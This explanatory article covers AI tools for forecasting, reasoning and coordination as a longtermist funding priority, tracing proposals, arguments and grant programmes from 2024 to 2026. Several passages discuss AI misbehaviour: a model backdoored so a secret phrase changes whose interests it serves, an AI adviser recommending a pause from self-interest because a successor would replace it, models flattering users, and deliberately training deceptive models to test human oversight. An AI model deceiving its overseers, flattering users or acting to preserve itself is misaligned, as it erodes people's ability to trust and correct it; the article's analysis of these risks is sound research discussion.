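# AI tools for forecasting, reasoning and collective decisions as a longtermist funding priority

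## What the tools are and why longtermists took an interest

AI tools for forecasting, reasoning and collective decisions help people find out what is true, judge what is likely to happen and decide together what to do. Most of them run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model learns from huge amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, and with further training it can answer questions, summarise documents and carry out research. Many firms build these tools to sell them. A smaller group of researchers and donors is interested in them because they expect AI to change the world very fast, and they think governments, companies and the public will make fewer disastrous mistakes if better tools for thinking arrive in time.

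Much of that circle accepts longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. If humanity survives, most of the people who will ever live are still to come, and longtermists think that distance in time doesn't make their lives matter less. They worry above all about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. A permanent world dictatorship would count as such a loss, even if no one died when it took power.

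Epistemics are the ways a person, group or society forms and corrects its beliefs, such as peer review or gossip. "AI for epistemics" is the common name for AI that helps people find out what is true. The Future of Life Foundation, which backs the field, prefers the term "AI for human reasoning" and uses it to include coordination tools, which help parties negotiate, reach agreements and check that everyone keeps them.

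The claim that catastrophes come mostly from mistakes links longtermism to epistemics. Hardly anyone in power wants human extinction or an AI takeover. Lukas Finnveden, who had worked on AI timelines at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, concluded in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) that most of the danger lies in "unforced errors" by people who underestimate it. Finnveden's own probability of an AI takeover would more than halve if people were going to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about that risk. (Of the events that a well-calibrated person calls 70% likely, about 70% happen.) This is one researcher's estimate, and a reader who thinks disasters come mostly from clashing interests will expect a smaller effect.

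### Four families of tools

Forecasting tools estimate the probability of future events. They mostly do judgmental forecasting, which covers events whose probabilities cannot be derived from a statistical model alone, such as the outcome of a border dispute. A shopkeeper could type into something like a search engine, ask whether a port strike will delay the Christmas stock, and get back a probability. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), a catalogue of nineteen possible technologies, calls this "ambient superforecasting". The name comes from superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate judgmental forecasts.

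Tools for claim checking and argument analysis work on what people have already written or said. For example, a tool might highlight a sentence in an article about a diet because it greatly overstates what the underlying study found, and let the reader trace the sentence's figure to its source.

Deliberation and negotiation tools help groups reach agreement. For example, if forty households that share a building have to decide how to pay for a new roof, an AI facilitator can collect each household's view, identify where they already agree and draft a split of the cost that most would accept. More ambitious designs bargain for each side, using confidential information that the other side never sees, or monitor whether the parties are keeping to a deal.

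The last kind of tool advises institutions. For example, it might brief a council officer the day before a vote on a flood barrier, covering the costs, the evidence and the likely effects of each option. It may use all the other kinds of tool, but it deserves separate treatment because an institution has to justify to others its reliance on the advice, and because mistakes harm people who never chose the adviser.

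The boundaries between these kinds of tools are loose. Forethought divides the same area into five clusters. One of them, "angels-on-the-shoulder", consists of personal aids such as a program that warns users when they are about to do something they might regret. Forethought presents all nineteen tools as early sketches and expects that some of the useful versions could look quite different.

### Who is involved

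Forethought's *About us* describes it as a research nonprofit that studies how to navigate the transition to a world with superintelligent AI. Its founders are Max Dalton, Tom Davidson, Amrit Sidhu-Brar and Will MacAskill, the philosopher who did most to popularise longtermism. The Future of Life Foundation helps start new organisations. In announcing its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, it expressed the hope that such work "could be decisive in averting existential risk".

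The largest funder of the five is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. Its founding partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had helped the couple give over $4 billion to causes from malaria to AI safety. According to *About FRI*, the Forecasting Research Institute develops forecasting methods and applies them to questions such as AI progress, bioweapons and nuclear risk.

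People can want these tools without being longtermists. The Cosmos Institute began in 2024, and its donors share a commitment to the principles of a free society, which doesn't require a view about the far future. Cosmos Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists human autonomy, truth-seeking and decentralisation as its themes and reports more than 150 funded projects.

### Before 2024

This interest predates the language models. Longtermism developed largely within effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to look for ways to do the most good. Some effective altruists had long regarded improving institutional decision-making as a cause in its own right, reasoning that a government that judges evidence well will handle every other problem better.

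Forecasting offered a way to measure progress on this rather vague ambition. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a tournament in which teams put probabilities on world events. A team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers won, and its best performers became known as superforecasters. Tetlock had started from the problem that political experts can avoid being proved wrong. 80,000 Hours' *Philip Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters*, an interview at an effective altruism conference, gives the example of the end of the Cold War. Liberals held that the Soviet Union was collapsing anyway and that Ronald Reagan had wasted hundreds of billions of dollars on defence, while conservatives held that a weaker America would have invited Soviet pressure. Either side could keep to its story indefinitely, which is harder to do when forecasts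 are stated as probabilities and scored.

Open Philanthropy funded forecasting research and platforms in these years, but forecasting had little effect on actual decisions, as people in the field acknowledged. Tegan (2022) wrote in *Announcing the Forecasting Research Institute (we're hiring)* that forecasting had "yet to realize its potential as a tool to inform decision-making". Part of the problem was that good forecasters are scarce and a careful forecast can take hours, while an official may need an answer the same afternoon.

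Meanwhile, a few people were trying to automate some of the work. Ought, a nonprofit in San Francisco, built Elicit, a research assistant that used early language models. When a user typed in a research question, Elicit searched for relevant papers, summarised each abstract's findings on the question in a sentence, and could fill a table with details such as sample sizes. Ought was ultimately more interested in questions whose answers nobody can score quickly, and it wanted systems whose intermediate steps a person could inspect. The models of the time made enough mistakes that users had to check those steps. Elicit became a separate company in 2023.

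### Finnveden's project list

On 3 January 2024 Finnveden published Forethought's *Project Ideas for Making Transformative AI Go Well*, a series of four lists of projects for a world that might get transformative AI within about ten years. Transformative AI means, roughly, AI that could automate almost all economically relevant human tasks. Finnveden deliberately left out alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, and thought most of the projects would be worth doing even if AI were guaranteed to be aligned. One list covers epistemics, and the other three cover governance during explosive growth, the moral status of digital minds, and a mix of backup plans and cooperation between AI systems.

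Finnveden, in *Project ideas*, gave three grounds for thinking that AI could improve on human inquiry. First, given progress on alignment, people might have better reason to believe that an AI system is reporting honestly than they usually have with a human expert. Second, investigation would require few resources, so society could gather overwhelming evidence on questions where it now has very little. The third ground, the most specific to language models, is that experimenters can control what a system has seen. They can't make a human analyst forget the past five years, but they can give a model whose training text stops in 2021 questions about 2022 whose answers they already know. They can then score a method of reasoning, revise it and test it again as often as they like. Finnveden also suggested sorting training text by date, so that a model would read history in order and practise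 prediction throughout.

This led to a proposal for subjects such as ethics, which have no ground truth, meaning no independent answer to check an output against. Researchers would identify the reasoning habits that work in subjects with ground truth and apply them to subjects without it. Finnveden was optimistic about this but offered no evidence that good habits transfer, and a method that predicts elections well could be useless for questions about the moral status of animals.

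Some of the projects were technical. Researchers could train models to state an argument as its supporters would, to search a user's opinions for contradictions, or to turn a vague claim into one that can be settled with a number. According to a footnote, a person who firmly believes one conspiracy theory may resolve contradictions by adopting several more. Finnveden also preferred drawing out abilities that models already have to adding new ones, because a hostile system would use hidden abilities.

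Other projects would create new institutions. One was a research organisation that would do for many subjects what GiveWell does for charities, publishing its reasoning in enough detail for outsiders to spot-check it. Another was a non-partisan government agency that would use the best AI to advise on policy. The model was the Congressional Budget Office, which Congress set up in the 1970s to reduce its dependence on the president's budget staff. Finnveden wanted such an agency in place before anyone knew which side of a controversy its AI would favour, because people would agree to it more easily then. Other proposals were for laws that might require chatbots paid for by political campaigns to cite a source for every claim, or to take the same position with every voter.

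*Project ideas* (2024), the same list on Forethought's own site, opens with two favourites: an organisation that starts using AI to investigate important questions, and legislation against bad persuasion. The pairing reflects the similar weight Finnveden gave to AI's benefits and risks. AI might become far better than people at persuasion. People might ask their assistants to shield them from views they find repugnant, some of which could be correct. And once AI makes the decisions that matter, people may be able to hold false beliefs without losing power. The list also argues for acting early because reputations take years to build and bad habits of thought can sustain themselves.

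### Shulman's interview

Finnveden credited many of these ideas to Carl Shulman, a researcher whose detailed descriptions of a world with superhuman AI had circulated widely among people working on AI risk. Later in 2024, Shulman explained the ideas at length on the 80,000 Hours podcast with host Rob Wiblin. The two sources therefore largely reflect the same line of thought.

Shulman's main example was COVID-19. Damage on the scale of $10 trillion would have justified spending $100 billion in one year to block a pandemic in the next. An AI adviser could have told local officials in Wuhan that reporting the outbreak was the reasonable course, which would have helped protect them from blame. In Washington, it could have shown the president that the Centers for Disease Control was holding up testing, and how the delay would hurt him at the next election. When the government paid for vaccines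 in advance, the adviser could have argued for spending ten times as much. Politicians fear blame for a vaccine that fails more than they hope for credit from one that works, but if everyone can see what a trusted adviser recommended, ignoring it becomes the riskier choice. Shulman chose these decisions knowing how they turned out, and the adviser in his example is always right.

Shulman was more concrete about how to build such an adviser. A language model already predicts text, so one that finished training in 2021 will give some answer when asked what happened in 2022. Developers can let it reason in steps, search for information and write code, and then use reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results, to favour the procedures that forecast accurately. Shulman judged the models of early 2024 "not very good at it yet", and saw a limit that better models would not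 remove, which is that there is only one history to learn from. Once training has corrected a model on whether a recession came in 2008, it has a hint about unemployment in 2009, so the second question is no longer an independent test. Predictions about the world economy therefore supply far fewer nearly independent lessons than predictions about a million separate workers.

In his interview, Shulman also discussed using rules of reasoning for questions that no outcome will ever settle. Anthropic, an AI company, had developed constitutional AI, in which a model judges which of two answers better follows a principle written in plain language. Those principles could also be epistemic, such as asking whether one would accept the same argument if it favoured the other party. Researchers could measure which rules improve accuracy on questions with known answers, keep the set small so that nobody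 can hide conclusions in it, and test whether a model with an incentive to deceive can still get a lie past the rules. As evidence that simple rules can make a large difference, Shulman cited human science. He said that around half of the results in prestigious journals hold up when others repeat the study, whereas studies that a journal accepts based on their plan, before the data exist, replicate about as well as they should.

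Wiblin raised three doubts that a sceptical social scientist might have. Some social questions may be unknowable without experiments that nobody can run, people may distrust even an adviser with a superb record, and politics is about power as much as knowledge. Shulman replied to the first that some people already forecast measurably better than others, so skill is possible. He replied to the second that leaders need not persuade everyone, since they could rely on systems that their own allies had built or audited. His answer on power is the weakest. He argued that if even 5% of voters took honest AI assessments seriously and switched sides accordingly, politicians would have to respond. But that depends on voters learning who caused a failure, and he granted that parties sometimes engineer failures because the public will blame someone else.

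Rivals would find it harder to trust an AI's advice. Countries with mature AI industries could each train their own adviser and see whether the answers agree, much as scientists of different religions agree on when the dinosaurs lived. Early on, though, one company or state may be well ahead and unwilling to share the system that gives it bargaining power. Its model might also contain a backdoor, so that a secret phrase changes whose interests it serves, and Shulman thought that nobody could yet reliably rule this out. He hoped that rivals could still get some use out of a stronger model they don't trust by checking its arguments with a weaker model of their own, because checking an argument is often easier than finding it.

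Shulman's best guess was that AI would come out "hugely in favour of improved epistemology", though he expected the total effect to be either much better or much worse than the present, with little chance of anything in between. He thought the good outcome was possible without a separate industry, because ordinary commercial work would develop most of the underlying skill. A coding agent, for example, has to predict whether its program will crash. He thought long-range forecasts of a policy's effects, though valuable to society, were unlikely to attract financing on that scale. In 2024, no one was systematically evaluating the big companies' models for honesty, and Shulman saw an opening for small outside groups, which have fewer resources than those companies but do not answer to them.

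## The argument for building some AI tools before others

Shulman and Finnveden gave reasons to think that AI could make societies reason better. That alone doesn't justify charitable funding, because useful technology usually gets developed without it. The case for funding depends on timing. A tool for spotting bad decisions is most valuable before people make the big ones, just as a vaccine is worth far more before an epidemic than after it. Trying to influence the order in which technologies arrive, so that the protective ones come first, is called differential technological development, an idea that dates from about 2002.

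### From Bostrom to defensive acceleration

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that bans are a weak safeguard because somebody will probably develop any technology that is feasible and profitable, and a single breach of a ban on something like a self-replicating weapon could be fatal. People have more influence over how fast each technology advances, and therefore over which ones arrive first. Bostrom proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. He considered a development neutral if it helped attackers and defenders equally.

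Bostrom thought some technologies would help against many threats at once. These included superintelligence and anything that makes people smarter, individually or collectively, though he conceded in a footnote that evil people would get smarter too. He wanted superintelligence early, partly because it could advise on policy and partly because humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway. Today's proposals would also use AI to advise on policy, but with weaker systems giving good advice before superintelligence exists.

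Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, turned the idea into a political position in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He agreed with the effective accelerationism movement, which wanted technology to advance as fast as possible, that delay does great harm. But he thought that direction matters too, and that the profit motive doesn't reliably lead to a good one. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and solar panels improved so much because decades of concern about the climate had brought in engineers and research money. Buterin called his alternative d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He traced the core idea to effective altruist writing on differential technology development.

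Buterin's main addition was decentralisation. Bostrom had been prepared, as a last resort, to let powerful states use force against a country that refused to regulate a deadly technology. Buterin distrusted plans that give a small group extreme power in the hope that it will use that power well. Switzerland could keep its loose, democratic government partly because its mountains make it hard to invade, and Buterin wanted technology that would give people elsewhere similar protection.

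The d/acc programme covers physical infrastructure, disease, computer security and what Buterin called "info-defense". In computer security, everyone can agree that a person who empties a stranger's online wallet is the attacker, but people arguing over whether a post is misleading often can't agree on who is attacking whom. Buterin therefore favoured tools that need no central referee, such as prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts.

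A year later, in *d/acc* (2025), Buterin wrote that the most compelling criticism had come from people in AI safety. They argued that the world could concentrate on building defences if strong AI were fifty years away, but that if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, someone also has to slow down the dangerous work. Buterin conceded much of this. His preferred first step was to make people legally liable for damage done with AI. If that proved too weak, he favoured building the capability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. In one version, industrial AI chips would need weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running.

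### Getting the tool before the danger

Two months after that essay, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt applied the same reasoning to AI itself in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). They argued that AI has many applications and that some of them lower existential risk. They divided these risk-lowering applications into tools for reasoning, tools for coordination, and tools aimed at particular dangers, such as AI that automates alignment research or helps detect a new virus early.

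They then explained why the market wouldn't supply these tools in time. They conceded that nobody is likely to bring a valuable application forward by decades, and that the possible gain may be only weeks for the most profitable or fashionable ones. But they thought deliberate effort could gain many months or even years where the rewards are weaker or the product is harder to imagine. Vaintrob added in a podcast that models can often do a task months before anyone builds a usable product from that ability. Some of the most important users, such as policymakers, also don't spend much on technology.

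A few months can matter when AI is improving quickly, because they may determine which of two abilities comes first. Suppose a model that can help design a dangerous virus appears in March, and a system that can detect an outbreak appears in May. Bringing the detector forward by three months would be extremely valuable. If the detector had been due the previous January, or not for another three years, the same effort would have changed much less.

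The last part of the argument is that one group can act alone. *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) points out that a campaign to delay a technology needs broad agreement, because if one investor drops a project, another can fund it. A group that wants to build something useful can start without that agreement, and few people will try to stop it. However, people building the dangerous technology have the same freedom. A small group can speed up a defence but may not do so fast enough, so the criticism that Buterin took seriously applies here too.

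Forethought describes four main ways to speed up an application:

- **Data.** A model needs examples of good work, or a way to grade its attempts, before it can get much better at a task. Someone who wants AI to help people avoid big mistakes could collect a dataset of known mistakes. Someone who wants better negotiation tools could write a benchmark, a standard test for comparing systems. A good benchmark gives developers a target and can let a system learn automatically, as DeepMind's AlphaGo did by playing Go against itself.
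- **Scaffolding.** This is the software around a model that breaks a task into steps and gives the model tools. The next generation of models may make it obsolete, but it can help a great deal until then. Vaintrob recalled a 2023 study by the research group Epoch AI, which found that scaffolding, extra training and better prompts could often match the effect of 5 to 30 times more computing power in a model's original training.
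- **Compute.** As AI takes over research, the people who decide how to use the computing power will increasingly decide which fields advance. Advocates could try to persuade AI companies and governments to reserve some of it for protective work.
- **Adoption.** Sometimes the technology works but people don't use it. A better interface, a trusted brand or stronger privacy protection might persuade a cautious ministry to try it.

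Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt concluded that perhaps 30% of the people working on existential risk should already be focusing on such applications, and that more than half might reasonably do so later. They thought the area was neglected relative to its importance and could absorb many people, who could work in parallel instead of competing for influence over a few political decisions. The 30% figure is a judgement for which they offered no calculation. They disclose in the appendices that the Future of Life Foundation supported Cotton-Barratt's work.

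### An illustration with numbers

An example with invented numbers can show how much a short speed-up might matter. Suppose that a tool's lag behind the danger it addresses follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 3 months and a standard deviation of 6 months. A negative lag means that the tool comes first. The chance of this is Φ(−3/6), or 30.9%, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

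If someone brings the tool forward by 2 months, the mean lag falls to 1 month and the chance that it comes first rises by about 12.5 percentage points, to Φ(−1/6), or 43.4%. In general, for a mean lag μ, standard deviation σ and speed-up s, the gain is Φ((s − μ)/σ) − Φ(−μ/σ). The table shows how the gain changes with the assumptions.

| Mean lag (months) | Standard deviation (months) | Speed-up (months) | Tool first without the speed-up | Tool first with it | Gain (percentage points) |
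|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 30.9% | 43.4% | 12.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 30.9% | 36.9% | 6.1 |
| 12 | 6 | 2 | 2.3% | 4.8% | 2.5 |
| 3 | 12 | 2 | 40.1% | 46.7% | 6.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 6.7% | 30.9% | 24.2 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 2 | 30.9% | 56.6% | 25.8 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1 | 30.9% | 43.4% | 12.5 |

The gains are calculated from unrounded figures. Speeding up a tool's development helps most when the tool is about as likely to arrive in time as not. It helps little if the tool is likely to arrive a year late, and the effect is smaller when arrival dates are very uncertain.

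In the last two rows, AI progresses twice as fast, which halves both the average lag and the spread. The same 2-month head start then adds 25.8 points, but the gain falls back to 12.5 if faster progress also halves the head start that people can achieve. Faster progress therefore makes the work more valuable only if the people doing it can still get a few months ahead.

A tool that comes first may still prevent nothing, because it may fail or decision-makers may ignore it. If coming first changes the outcome in only one case out of five, the 12.5 points shrink to 2.5.

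### Which improvements last

A head start is worth more if its effects persist. In the August 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden argued that early choices may affect how well a society can reason later. Politics and self-interest already make people's beliefs worse than today's technology would allow, and those pressures won't disappear when better AI arrives. Bad habits of thought also persist because people who reason badly find it hard to see which methods would help. Who gets the tools first could also matter. If a government had a powerful forecasting system long before the opposition did, the opposition would struggle to check the government's claims.

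Finnveden regarded these arguments as plausible but less solid than the case that AI's influence on reasoning matters. Finnveden found it as easy to imagine AI companies putting constant effort into forecasting and strategy as putting almost everything into technical research. Finnveden took this as a hint that the outcome is still open, but admitted that it might only reflect ignorance about which future is coming.

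The essay also distinguishes AI that helps with "understanding" from AI that helps with "building". Understanding includes forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy, while building includes coding, AI research, biological research and robotics. Finnveden suspected, but was not confident, that the world would be safer if understanding advanced faster, because new technologies can cause accidents or fall into the wrong hands.

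Building things and understanding the world must need different methods if anyone is to speed up one without the other. Finnveden pointed to four differences, each with exceptions. Builders usually get better feedback from experiments, and precise mathematical models help them more. Their problems are also easier to split into specialised parts, whereas understanding a political crisis means combining messy evidence from many fields. Political bias is also a bigger obstacle to understanding than to building. The distinction is useful but imperfect, since a system that can predict which experiments will succeed helps with both.

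Finnveden's other concern was that today's work might soon be worthless. General methods that use more computing power tend to overtake systems built on human expertise, a pattern AI researchers call the "bitter lesson". A forecasting program with a fixed series of hand-written steps is therefore a poor long-term investment, while one that writes forecasting questions and scores the answers once the outcomes are known should become more useful as computing power grows. Finnveden also advised against competing with industry on things it already has huge incentives to develop, such as better agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own.

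Some work needs to start early because it can't be rushed later. Researchers can test models on past events, but they can't do the same with human volunteers, so a study of which AI arguments help people make accurate predictions about the coming year takes a year. Finnveden also saw some value in prototypes that would soon be out of date, since an impressive demonstration might persuade an AI company or a government to invest. That effect was uncertain, because decision-makers may judge AI mainly by their general impression of how clever the latest model is.

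### When AI does the building

In April 2026, Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* updated the argument for a world in which AI systems do much of the research and programming. In 2024, the main obstacle was that the models weren't good enough. By 2026, many useful tools could probably have run on existing models, but nobody had put in the work to build them. As AI takes over that work, Forethought expects other inputs to become scarce.

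One of them is compute, because automated research may need a great deal of it, and the best tools may come from whoever can afford the most. Another is adoption, since even an excellent tool won't help if the right people don't trust it. The third is a way to check whether a tool is any good. Coding agents improved quickly partly because it's easy to test whether a program works. Forecasts can also be scored against events, but it's much harder to tell whether an explanation has clarified a problem or only satisfied the reader. Developers can ask people to judge, but human judgement becomes relatively more expensive as AI makes the rest of the research cheaper.

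This changes the value of the four ways to speed up a tool. Writing scaffolding by hand looks less worthwhile if an AI system will soon do it in an afternoon. Recording how experts reason looks more worthwhile, because their meetings and decisions will still happen at human speed. Forethought also recommends persuading AI companies, governments and large donors to plan to spend computing power on these tools. Groups with less money could test the tools and publish the results, which should cost less than building them.

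Automation will help irresponsible builders too. Building a good misinformation tracker currently takes editorial judgement and expert knowledge, which Forethought thinks responsible groups have more of. When it mainly takes computing power, propagandists can buy that as well. Forethought worries most about tools that mislead people without anyone noticing, and tools that win people's trust early and keep it without deserving it.

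Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk and philosophy, has suggested that an AI adviser that was good enough at strategy might recognise that letting AI design ever more capable successors was too dangerous. Neither it nor anyone else would yet know how to keep those successors safe, so it could try to persuade people to pause. This would partly answer Buterin's critics, since work on protective tools could itself lead to a slowdown.

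The proposal depends on the adviser being reasonably well aligned and on people listening to it. An AI company that wants to continue development could train its models not to raise concerns about doing so. Models also tend to tell users what they want to hear, and if different groups consult different systems, the cautious groups may stop while the others race ahead. An AI adviser might also have its own motive for recommending a pause, because the next model would replace it. People would therefore need to check its reasons, just as they would if it recommended going faster.

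### Could this speed up AI as a whole?

People who think AI is already advancing too quickly have reason to worry about any project that makes it more useful. A forecasting benchmark gives companies another target to optimize for, and a system that automates safety research may also be able to automate other AI research.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt replied that this depends on the application. A negotiation tool contributes little to AI research. It might attract some investment to AI, but it would also occupy talented people who could otherwise have worked on more powerful models. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt therefore expected its net effect to be very small, but granted that automating research could have a larger one. In those cases, they would weigh the benefit of having the tool sooner against that of having more time to prepare for powerful AI.

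In the illustration above, suppose that the work that brings the tool forward by 2 months also brings the danger forward by half a month. The tool then arrives only 1.5 months earlier relative to the danger, and the improvement falls from 12.5 percentage points to 9.3. People working on other defences also have two weeks less to prepare.

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, its public call for projects on AI forecasting and reasoning, addressed the same worry. The funder acknowledged that its grants might produce useful training data or encourage developers to pursue higher benchmark scores. It still thought the overall effect was more likely to be good, because the funding was modest, the projects would focus on particular uses rather than fundamental improvements to models, and the tools could make models more transparent and better calibrated. It also tried to define the call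 so as not to reward work on agentic or deceptive abilities.

The fact that its funding is modest is a reasonable defence of a single grant programme. That defence would be harder to use if 30% of the existential-risk field moved into this work and AI companies gave it a large share of their computing power. Supporters of that plan would have to rely on the other two reasons, which nobody has measured.

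The pace of progress in 2026 weakens this objection in one way and strengthens it in another. The leading companies now spend so much, and their own models do so much of the research, that a donor's project is unlikely to noticeably affect general progress. But more happens each month, so losing a month of preparation does more harm. The objection now looks fairly weak against claim checkers and negotiation tools, but still serious against tools that automate research.

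### Would companies build the tools anyway?

Shulman had expected ordinary commercial work to develop most of the skills that a good AI adviser needs, and Coefficient Giving partly agreed. It expected companies to build capable general assistants and reduce obvious errors, since customers would leave a legal research tool that invents court cases. But it thought many subtler errors and biases would survive because companies lose no money from them. Flattery may even help sales, since users often like an assistant that mildly agrees with them, but it makes the assistant's advice worse. Coefficient Giving therefore wanted public tests of qualities such as truthfulness and consistency, hoping developers would compete to do well on them.

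Even where the market is slow, charitable money may only replace private money. If a donor pays for a tool that a company was about to build, the company may move on to something else, leaving little overall gain. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accepted that this will often happen but thought the market might take a year or two to adjust. Donors could also choose tools that companies have little reason to build, or work that is hard to automate because it depends on people. Vaintrob argued that even an advantage lasting from one generation of models to the next could be valuable if it came at a dangerous time.

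Rapid AI progress strengthens the objection for many products. A donor who spends months choosing a project and another year building it may find that a new general model does the same job better. In 2026 Forethought itself believed there was probably already enough appetite for investment in forecasting tools. It suggested that the most useful contribution might be data infrastructure, including models trained only on data from before a set date.

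So there is little reason for a charity to pay for another general forecasting program. The case is stronger for an independent test of whether popular models flatter their users, because the companies with the most to lose from bad results are unlikely to publish them. It's also stronger for helping public institutions prepare to use these tools, since a better model won't do that for them.

### Will wisdom fall behind?

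Wei Dai objects that AI may naturally speed up progress in the wrong subjects. Developers improve a model by giving it many problems and marking its answers. A computer can check a mathematical proof or run code to test it. But nobody can mark an answer about the moral status of digital minds, and the results of a national strategy may not be clear for decades.

Today's models make this imbalance worse because they learn much less from each example than people do. They compensate by training on enormous numbers of examples, which works only in subjects with plenty of data and quick feedback. As a result, AI may create new technologies, and the social problems they bring, faster than it helps people decide what to do about them. This would be unintended differential technological development in the wrong direction.

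An AI system that learns from as few examples as a person does could remedy this, but it would probably also get better at everything else, including building more powerful AI. Dai has therefore asked whether anyone can make AI good at subjects with little data without greatly speeding up AI in general. One approach is to collect much better examples of good reasoning on vague questions, and another is to build scaffolding that gets better judgement out of existing models. No one has yet shown that either can close the gap.

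Finnveden's essay for Forethought added detail to the earlier proposal to learn good reasoning habits from questions with known answers. For events in the next few days, AI systems could generate vast numbers of questions and learn from the results. For events one to twelve months away, there would be less data, but researchers could still compare different ways of reasoning and teach models the ones that work best. For events more than a year away, researchers would have to rely on human feedback, guided by what they had learned from the shorter forecasts. Finnveden wanted those lessons in a form people can understand, such as whether arguments from analogy tend to work, because people couldn't safely apply a method they don't understand to questions whose answers they can't check.

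Finnveden also proposes that some researchers train models to mislead people as subtly as possible. If people advised by these models accepted terrible forecasts about the coming months without noticing, they should assume that a deceptive system could fool them about the coming decades too. Such a test would expose some of the danger, but it wouldn't show whether good habits transfer to questions that nobody can check.

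Progress since then fits Dai's worry fairly well. The most impressive AI results of 2026 have been in mathematics and software, where computers can check the work. General models have improved at other things too, and Forethought expects most reasoning tools to become fairly useful just by relying on a model's ordinary good sense. It expects problems when developers try to make these tools excellent. In conceptual research, people are bad at telling whether an idea is true or merely satisfying, so a model that learns from their approval could become more persuasive without reasoning any better.

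## How the money is given, and what happened to it

In subjects where nobody can check the answers, donors also can't easily tell whether a project has worked. One cheap way to start is to offer a prize and see what people send in. Since 2024, funders have also tried a hackathon, a fellowship, small fast grants, a multimillion-dollar call for proposals and a start-up incubator. The largest of these, Coefficient Giving's call for proposals, shrank less than three weeks after its deadline, when the funder decided to close the fund behind it.

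### Prizes for essays and prototypes

Cotton-Barratt's *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* offered $25,000 in prizes in April 2024 for writing on how AI could take over kinds of thinking where there are no known answers to check against. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, ran the contest jointly. Cotton-Barratt used "wisdom" to mean thinking that is good at avoiding large-scale errors, such as a plan that works against its original goal even though each step is clever and follows sensibly from the last. "Philosophy" meant looking for answers by thought alone, when nobody can observe them. Entrants could suggest ways to test models on such questions, or work out which audits or track records would let voters trust an AI's advice.

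The judges were two academic philosophers, a researcher who studies AI systems' decision theories, and Andreas Stuhlmüller, who founded Ought and now runs Elicit. Wei Dai was going to be the fifth judge but withdrew because of timing. The contest drew 90 entries, according to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*. The organisers had planned a first prize of $10,000. The judges instead gave four prizes of $7,000, $6,000, $4,000 and $3,000, plus ten of $500, which suggests that no entry was much better than the rest.

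Rudolf Laine won the top prize for essays that distinguish two ways of solving a problem. A person can search through the options on the spot, or rely on what past experience has worked out, as a cook does with a family recipe. Laine argued that much of wisdom is of the second kind, and that it will probably matter less as AI makes the world change faster. David Manley, one of the philosophers on the panel, objected that people also inherit superstitions. He argued that wise people know why they are relying on an old practice, and that nobody should want an AI whose insights seem deep but come without reasons that others can check. This matters for the design of AI advisers, because one trained to imitate wise people might pick up their conclusions without their reasons.

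Another winner, Chris Leong, compared four ways of training a wise AI, including training it to imitate people the developer considers wise. Gabriel Recchia asked in his winning essay whether people should just build more datasets. The judges published their criticisms with the results and warned readers to be sceptical of the second-placed essay, Thane Ruthenis's ambitious attempt to define wisdom and philosophy precisely. Linh Chi Nguyen, the decision-theory researcher, also had reservations about highly conceptual work in general, because it takes so long to have any practical effect.

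In early 2025, Elicit and Manifund, a platform for charitable funding, held a hackathon on AI for epistemics, where people built software in a short time and showed it to judges. About 40 people took part, the judges saw nine projects, and three winners shared $10,000. The organisers thought the time was right because one person with a coding assistant could now turn a written description into a working prototype during the event.

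One team used language models to check 100 published papers for errors serious enough to justify a retraction. Most teams had less evidence that their tools worked, and one or two lucky cases can make a weak tool look good. Another entrant highlighted the passages of an online essay that its commenters disputed. Someone else wrote only a prompt, which made a chatbot argue back instead of agreeing. A platform that added simulated participants to a debate had no working demonstration on the day, and the builder of a tool for comparing options was unimpressed by the model's suggestions. The organisers had opened the event by asking how anyone would know whether such a tool improves people's thinking. Nine short demonstrations couldn't answer that, but they did show how little work a first version now takes. Prizes are still used, most recently in the 2026 Epistemic Case Study Competition.

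### The 2025 fellowship

The Future of Life Foundation paid people to set other work aside, whereas people competing for a prize need another income while they work. The foundation's Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning was planned to run for 12 weeks, from 14 July to 3 October 2025, and offered each fellow a stipend of $25,000 to $50,000 and a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area. The stipend was equivalent to about $108,000 to $217,000 a year, enough for many researchers and engineers to take a summer away from a job.

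The foundation placed the programme somewhere between a research fellowship and a start-up incubator. Fellows would work out which tools for coordination or epistemics were worth building, discuss them with experts in related fields, and then write plans and build prototypes. At the end they would present their work to possible funders, including the foundation, which was willing in some cases to keep supporting a fellow or help start a new organisation. The foundation therefore chose fellows when most of them had little to show, but could wait to choose projects until it had prototypes to try.

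The foundation hoped that better tools could make races between rivals less intense and stop narrow groups from exploiting people who are less well organised, whether powerful AI arrives suddenly or gradually.

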